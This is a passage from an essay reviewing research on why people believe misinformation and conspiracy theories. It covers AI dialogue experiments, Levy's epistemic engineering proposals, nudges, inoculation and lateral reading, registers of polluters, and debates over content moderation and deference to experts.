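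The conversations with the AI might have worked because, for example, people trusted a machine that seemed neutral or enjoyed having a patient listener. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed the possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and told others that they were in a debate with it. They instructed the model to inform people without trying to persuade them, or to write about half as much. In the second experiment, they replaced the conversation with a single message. The effect persisted in all these variations and shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade people without evidence or arguments.

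Most of these variations had only about 130 participants each, and Costello and colleagues had planned the first experiment to detect a halving of the effect. They might therefore have missed some contribution from a neutral manner or a longer answer, but facts and arguments clearly accounted for most of the effect.

Costello and colleagues present this as a challenge to the view that conspiracy theories serve social needs and so resist evidence, and they cite Williams among those who hold it. Williams can partly answer the challenge, since his account also implies that a belief should weaken when a model refutes people's reasons for it. But he would then expect people to find new reasons before long, because so many suppliers offer them, and two months later they apparently hadn't. His theory may not apply to many of these beliefs, since few people would lose a friend by changing their minds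 about, for example, who shot President Kennedy.

A theory bound up with group loyalties would be a harder case for him. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the method also reduces beliefs that have been central to prejudice against Jews for centuries. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* that it also reduces belief in theories about events that are still going on.

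The poor-thinking explanation predicted part of the result, since strong counterevidence may make people stop and think. But if believers had only failed to reflect, getting them to think again would have been enough. The experiments suggest that they also needed facts they didn't have. Nobody has yet completely separated the effects of reflection and new facts, because the model told to avoid facts was also told to avoid reasoning. An experimenter could try to separate them by having the AI ask probing questions without supplying information. A strong version of the epistemic vice explanation, on which believers are too closed-minded to listen, fit the results worst.

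The results support the environmentalist explanation's causal claim. People who received better information came to hold better beliefs, even though their friends and character hadn't changed. The results fit less well with Levy's emphasis on deference, because the arguments mattered a great deal and the model's apparent motives hardly mattered. He could reply that the participants couldn't check most of the facts, so they were still taking somebody's word for them. That seems right, but they relied on an unfamiliar source that they knew was meant to change their minds. A test of his view would give people the same arguments and vary how competent they thought the source was.

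In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether people follow bad arguments as well as good ones by having AI models argue for and against conspiracy theories. The models could both raise and lower belief, though large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory. A later correction reversed the increases in belief. Telling a model to say only what was accurate made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

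Levy would expect this result from people who reason well about misleading evidence, since nobody can detect a false claim without some means of checking it. The result gives less support to the idea that people are vigilant, because vigilance should have made the false case noticeably less persuasive. It also counts against the idea that people believe conspiracy theories only when they already want to, because the models could create such beliefs as well as strengthen existing ones.

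Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against the conspiracy theories greatly improved these posts, while arguments in favour had little effect. People who had come to find a false theory more plausible apparently weren't eager to share it. If real networks work the same way, this gives some support to Levy's claim that people filter out some falsehoods when they repeat what they hear, although the false stories that get through will come from the people most eager to share them.

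## What the rival explanations imply for remedies

The environmentalist explanation suggests improving the information people receive. Williams's theory suggests changing what people gain from their beliefs, and explanations based on flaws in individual thinking suggest training people to think better. But a remedy can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong, so trials of remedies are better evidence of what to do than of why people are misinformed.

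Levy describes most of the familiar remedies as attempts to make up for a deficit. If people lack information, experts should broadcast more of it, and if they lack skill in reasoning, schools should teach it. His own remedy is epistemic engineering, the deliberate management of the epistemic environment.

### Protecting the signs of expertise

Levy says he is not the right person to draw up policy, but he makes some specific suggestions, including one about predatory journals. Beall kept a list of these journals from 2008 to 2016, and pressure from publishers may have been one reason he stopped. Levy would like the scientific community to keep a shared list, because publishers would find a group harder to intimidate. It would be more lenient than Beall's and name only journals that nearly everyone agrees are bad. Universities would refuse to pay these journals' fees, and researchers would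 get no credit for publishing in them. Levy expects most of the journals to close for lack of money.

He also wants researchers to register their hypotheses and methods before they begin. If journals published every registered study and nothing else, a doctor reading about a useless drug would see the nineteen trials that showed no benefit as well as the one that showed a benefit by chance.

Exaggeration is harder to stop. Most researchers might prefer a world without hype, but a researcher who gives it up alone loses attention, and perhaps grants, to those who don't. Levy compares this to ordinary pollution, where a firm that cleans up alone bears the cost and makes little difference. Solving such problems usually takes some coercion, especially when some of the polluters like things as they are. The United States and the European Union could, for example, make research funding depend on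 responsible dealings with the media. Levy has more hope that scientific bodies will regulate themselves, because governments often ignore experts once a question becomes political.

Levy wants the media to cover competing views roughly in proportion to how many experts hold them. He has argued that similar reasons may justify denying some speakers a platform, since an invitation to speak is a recommendation. If sensationalist outlets won't cooperate, reputable scientists could stop talking to them, and the public might learn that only charlatans appear there. That could work on people who already trust scientists, but Ann might take the scientists' absence as a sign that the outlet was independent.

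Ryan proposes a public register of epistemic polluters, on which experts and certain institutions could be listed for dishonest testimony. He justifies this by their special role in the epistemic environment. Experts who made honest mistakes would not be listed. Simpson and Handfield describe Blake-Turner as favouring a stricter rule, under which people are accountable for spreading falsehoods even when they had no way of knowing better. A strict rule would cover more falsehoods, but it would also give honest experts a reason to keep quiet about anything uncertain.

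Ryan's narrower rule would miss much pollution. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model passes on only genuine results, and the headline about the doctor who died after his vaccination was true. The register could cover such cases only if its keepers counted misleading selection as dishonesty, which would require them to judge people's motives.

### Nudges as honest recommendations

A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any option. For instance, a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level will sell more of it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, think nudges exploit the fact that we are "somewhat mindless, passive decision makers". They defend nudging partly by arguing that nobody can avoid it, since something has to be at eye level. Critics object that it manipulates people by bypassing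 their reason.

Levy thinks both sides are wrong because he sees nudges in general, such as default savings rates, as implicit recommendations. On his view, a cafeteria that puts cakes at eye level is already implicitly recommending them. Levy argues that critics who want the arrangement left alone are defending bad advice in the name of respect for reason.

Levy doesn't claim that every nudge is honest. Some towns have painted fake potholes on roads to slow traffic. He takes no position on whether these are wrong, but says that if they are, it is for the same reason as a well-meant lie. His defence also depends on people treating nudges as advice, and Gadsby's proposed test with random defaults could check whether they do.

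In a commentary on the book, Rie Iizuka and Chie Kobayashi argue that nudges must be transparent as well as honest. By Levy's account, they reason that a person who can't see a nudge will find it hard to resist and can't judge whether it serves her own idea of a good life. He replies that this applies to advice of every kind, and that a nudge's purpose is often obvious. Employees understand that a default savings rate is meant to balance their current income against their retirement income. The reply works less well for a social media feed, where a user can't easily tell whether a story is at the top because it matters or because it keeps people scrolling.

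Iizuka and Kobayashi also ask who should design the nudges, which Levy concedes is an important question he neglected. People may reasonably suspect that a nudge serves some other group's interests, so he agrees that design needs more diverse voices and more consultation. He makes a similar concession about science, where members of some groups have had little chance to take part and have good reason to distrust institutions that ignore what they say. Giving them a say would make the process fairer and, on Levy's theory, would also give them evidence of goodwill, which is one of the things they look for in a source.

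### Changing what a belief pays

If Williams is right, better information will do little for Erin as long as accepting it would create awkwardness with her friends that is as bad for her as losing $200. A remedy would have to make accuracy more rewarding or disagreement less awkward. Paying people to be accurate is hardly practical for a whole country, and the Fox viewers went back to their old habits when the payments stopped.

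Making it less risky to disagree with one's group looks more promising, and Levy recommends some measures that might do this, though for different reasons. In his 2026 article he suggests finding messengers who share the audience's values, such as evangelical pastors who accept evolution or chief executives who want action on the climate. He cites evidence that people who speak against their own party's line are especially persuasive, perhaps because listeners infer that the evidence was strong. Williams could add that a congregation risks less by accepting evolution once its pastor has. But such people are increasingly hard to find, and Levy expects audiences to doubt their credentials because of what they say.

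He also wants to separate scientific claims from the political views that usually accompany them, so that warning about the climate no longer marks someone as a member of the other party. A conservative would then have less reason to distrust the scientists and less to lose by agreeing with them.

Levy also recommends that institutions become more trustworthy. Conspiracy theories appeal most to people who feel that they are losing out, and he thinks such people are often right that official advice gives their interests less weight. He says the best way to convince them otherwise is to actually value their well-being, which he admits will be difficult and slow.

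### What training achieves

Ryan told The Irish Times that protecting the epistemic environment takes individual as well as collective action. The best-known individual remedy is a course in critical thinking, but Levy says there is little evidence that such courses improve reasoning outside the classroom. He also thinks they are misconceived, because most of the claims we can check on our own take no special skill to check, and we can't check the harder ones without relying on others.

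People reason better together. Only about 10 per cent of people solve the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, by themselves, but about 70 per cent do in groups. One clever member per group can't fully explain this difference, because the chance that a group of five includes someone who could solve the puzzle alone is only 41 per cent. Levy reports some evidence that practice in arguing with others also improves people's later reasoning on their own, although the effects are fairly small.

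Accuracy prompts, one of several quicker remedies psychologists have tested, remind people to think about whether a story is true before they share it. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled 20 of their own experiments with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10 per cent relative to a control group. This doesn't show that the prompts changed what people believed, since people may believe things they don't share.

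Inoculation teaches people to recognize a misleading technique, such as a false choice between two options, by showing them a harmless example. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran short videos that did this as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers tested within a day were about 5 per cent better at recognizing the techniques. Maertens and colleagues (2025) followed 11,759 participants for longer, across five experiments. The effects of written and video lessons could last a month, while those of games seemed to fade faster. Reminders helped people retain what they had learned.

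It matters whether such training makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of inoculation games and found that players mainly became more willing to call any headline false. But Simchon and colleagues (2025) pooled more than thirty inoculation experiments and found that participants became better at telling reliable news from unreliable.

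When falsehoods are rare, training that makes people better at telling true stories from false ones can still lead them to reject more additional true stories than false ones. Suppose Mia reads 1,000 stories, of which 10 are false, and training makes her reject a further 10 per cent of the false ones and a further 1 per cent of the true ones. She will reject one more false story and about ten more true ones. The training is still worthwhile if believing the false story would have done more harm than missing ten true ones, or if she mostly reads sources where falsehoods are common.

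Lateral reading involves leaving an unfamiliar website to find out what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew asked professional fact-checkers and Stanford students to compare the websites of the American College of Pediatricians and the American Academy of Pediatrics. The fact-checkers read laterally and soon discovered what kind of organization the College was, while more than half of the students thought its page was the more reliable. In a later study of 499 high-school students, Wineburg and colleagues (2022) found that those given six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading improved significantly more at judging online sources than those who did not have the lessons.

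This result is in tension with Levy's claim that even great effort could improve people's discernment only very marginally, since six lessons are not a great effort. But the lessons teach something quite close to what he recommends, because a lateral reader relies on other people's knowledge of a source instead of trying to judge its arguments. The method also has a weakness he would expect, which is that Ann would look up an unfamiliar climate website on the sites she already trusts.

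### Choosing how cautious to be

Someone who lives among unreliable sources has to decide how cautious to be in the meantime. The philosopher J. Adam Carter addresses this problem in a talk in the University of Glasgow's *Information Integrity Insights Sessions* (2026). He starts from William James's point that finding truth and avoiding error are different aims. A person who believes everything she hears accepts every truth that reaches her along with every error, while a person who believes nothing accepts neither. Carter proposes a formula for where to stand between these extremes that takes into account how severe the pollution is, how different kinds of pollution interact, and how good the evidence is.

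The formula is hard to apply if you can't tell how polluted your surroundings are, which Carter thinks is increasingly common now that people can make convincing fake videos. For these cases he recommends "zetetic satisficing", improving your position by indirect inquiry before you commit yourself. He derives it from minimax regret, a rule for choosing when you can't assign probabilities. You work out how much worse each option could be, at most, than the best choice you could have made, and pick the option with the smallest such gap.

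Suppose Mia finds a story on a site she doesn't know. If the site is good, 95 per cent of its stories are true, and if it is bad, 40 per cent are. A true belief is worth 1 to her and a false one is worth −3. Checking whether the site is good would take time and effort she values at 0.2, and she would then believe the story only if the site was good.

| | Good site | Bad site | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
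| Believe the story | 0.80 | −1.40 | 1.40 |
| Ignore it | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Find out about the site first | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

Finding out about the site is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is always close to the best, and Mia can choose it without knowing how common bad sites are. Lateral reading is one way to find out. The calculation assumes that she can easily learn the truth about the site, which pollution may prevent. Lateral reading also helps only people who realize that they don't know how reliable a source is, so it wouldn't help Ann, who thinks she knows.

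### Who decides what counts as pollution?

Every proposal for cleaning up the information environment needs someone to decide which journals, experts and claims are bad. Levy would mostly leave this to scientists, but climate sceptics distrust scientists. He accepts that the public will be wary of measures by institutions it already distrusts, and expects benefits only in the longer term.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 experts are dishonest. People who run a register of dishonest experts fairly might list 30 of them, along with 10 honest experts by mistake. If people with something to hide took over the register, they might instead list 2 dishonest experts and 285 honest ones who had criticized them.

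| | Fair keepers | Captured register |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest experts listed | 30 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Honest experts listed | 10 of 950 | 285 of 950 |
| Share of listed experts who are dishonest | 75% | less than 1% |

Someone who knows that the keepers are fair should be 75 per cent sure that a listed expert is dishonest. Someone who thinks the register is equally likely to be fair or captured should be only about 10 per cent sure, compared with 5 per cent for an expert chosen at random. The register is therefore of little use to the people it is most meant to help, unless they already have some reason to trust its keepers.

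Dividing the task among several bodies might reduce the danger. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues against centralized control by law and technology, particularly where AI models are treated as better judges than people. It recommends many human intermediaries who challenge one another, because passing on knowledge requires the trust of nonexperts as well as trust among experts.

If five independent bodies each judge a source correctly 80 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If a polluter captures one of the five and makes it always give the wrong answer, the majority will still be right about 82 per cent of the time. If there were only one central body, a polluter who captured it would control every verdict. But having several bodies protects people only if they follow the majority, and Ann might well follow the one body that agreed with her.

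### Polluters who fight back

Dutilh Novaes doubts that epistemic engineering can solve a largely political problem. People pollute the environment because they benefit from it, so they will resist a clean-up. They also spread false ideas about who is competent and well-meaning, which can turn the public against those cleaning it up. She agrees with Schliesser that the pollution is likely to continue as long as unscrupulous people have the power to produce it.

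Dutilh Novaes's example is the Brazilian presidential election of October 2022. The incumbent, Jair Bolsonaro, and his supporters ran a systematic disinformation campaign that cast doubt on the country's very reliable electronic voting system. The Supreme Court tried to counter it, and a bitter political battle followed. She says the court could respond because there was still enough balance between the branches of government. Without that balance, Bolsonaro's side might have decided what counted as disinformation.

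Levy suggested in a footnote that deceivers can exploit us only to a limited extent, because we notice how well we are doing. For instance, voters turn against a government when the economy falters. Dutilh Novaes finds this too optimistic, and hard to reconcile with Levy's view that direct evidence plays a small part in most of what we believe. Levy's suggestion is least convincing about the climate, where a voter who is wrong notices no consequences for years.

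Levy doesn't dispute her main point. He accepts that strategic resistance leaves no room for optimism about his proposals, which fits his general pessimism about repairing the information environment. He himself cites the American health department as an institution that the wrong people have captured.

The better a society teaches people to trust official bodies, the more damage someone can do by capturing them. This is a reason to pair Levy's remedies with some training for individuals, since people who know how to look up a source have at least some chance of noticing when an official one has changed. A captured government could change the school curriculum too, but adults would keep the habits they had learned.

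### How moderation can threaten knowledge

Like Blake-Turner, Harris (2024) argues in *Misinformation, Content Moderation, and Epistemology* that misinformation can damage trust as well as cause false beliefs. He adds that it can distort how people see the evidence, and that heavy-handed attempts to suppress it may make matters worse.

Harris illustrates the loss of trust with Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer who went on fighting the Second World War on a Philippine island for almost thirty years after it ended. Onoda's training had taught him to expect fake messages, so he dismissed newspapers and signed family photographs as forgeries. When his brother came to the island and sang to him through a microphone, Onoda at first thought it was a very good imitation. When the singer's voice cracked with emotion, Onoda took this as proof that he was an impostor. Harris worries that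 constant news about fakes could make ordinary people similarly suspicious.

Moderation can also remove evidence that would have reassured people. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new vaccine has a serious side effect. She would have an 80 per cent chance of seeing reports of it online if it did, and a 10 per cent chance if it didn't. If she sees none, her estimate should fall to about 5 per cent. Removing all such reports would protect her from false ones, but if she knows the platform does this, seeing none gives her no evidence about the vaccine, and her estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

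Harris still sees reasons for platforms to act on misinformation. He points out that studies that find little of it often define it narrowly and look mainly at Western countries, and that a small number of deceived voters can matter in a close election. He favours collaborative forms of moderation that extend users' agency instead of replacing it. A platform that left doubtful reports up and let users add context would preserve the evidence Nora needs, but some people would read the report and skip the context.

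### Who questions the authorities?

The people who compile a list of bad journals or a register of dishonest experts have to examine track records, methods and conflicts of interest, rather than simply defer to whoever seems authoritative. Simpson and Handfield's second objection to Levy is that his remedies depend on this scrutiny, but he can't count it as rational if it is rational to defer to authorities just because one's group recognizes them.

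Levy could say that ordinary believers should defer while the people who look after the environment should question. Simpson and Handfield reply that he would need a principled way to say who should do which, and that finding one would itself take critical thinking. They add that groups learn best when their members use different methods. The value of experimenting depends on how many others are already doing it. If everyone in a town eats at the same restaurant, nobody finds a better one, but if everyone tries a new place every night, they eat a lot of bad meals.

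Levy denies that he recommends uncritical deference, and he agrees that a mixture of methods works best. He says that "good dissent is local dissent," meaning that everyone should defer on most subjects but be willing to dissent in the narrow area where they are really expert.

This rule suits the list of journals quite well, since psychologists can judge psychology journals and chemists can judge chemistry journals. It is harder to apply when a whole field or government department may have gone wrong, because insiders may have an interest in denying it and outsiders lack the expertise. Beall was a librarian who judged journals in many fields outside his own. If expertise in publishers qualified him to do so, a conspiracy theorist could claim to be qualified by expertise in cover-ups, and the rule would need another way to tell the two claims apart.

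In the 2026 article, Levy cites evidence that groups of experts do even better when non-experts join their discussions. Outsiders might help by asking questions that the experts have to answer, without overruling the experts. That would fit his advice never to reject what experts say without help from other experts, but it gives outsiders a larger part in good inquiry than the phrase "local dissent" suggests.

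Levy's own book is dissent that isn't very local. It draws on psychology, anthropology and several other fields to argue against a widely held view of how people should think. Levy points out that he relies heavily on other researchers' work, but admits that he hasn't resolved the tension. He asks readers, half in jest, to adopt his view so that he can comfortably recommend deferring to the new majority.
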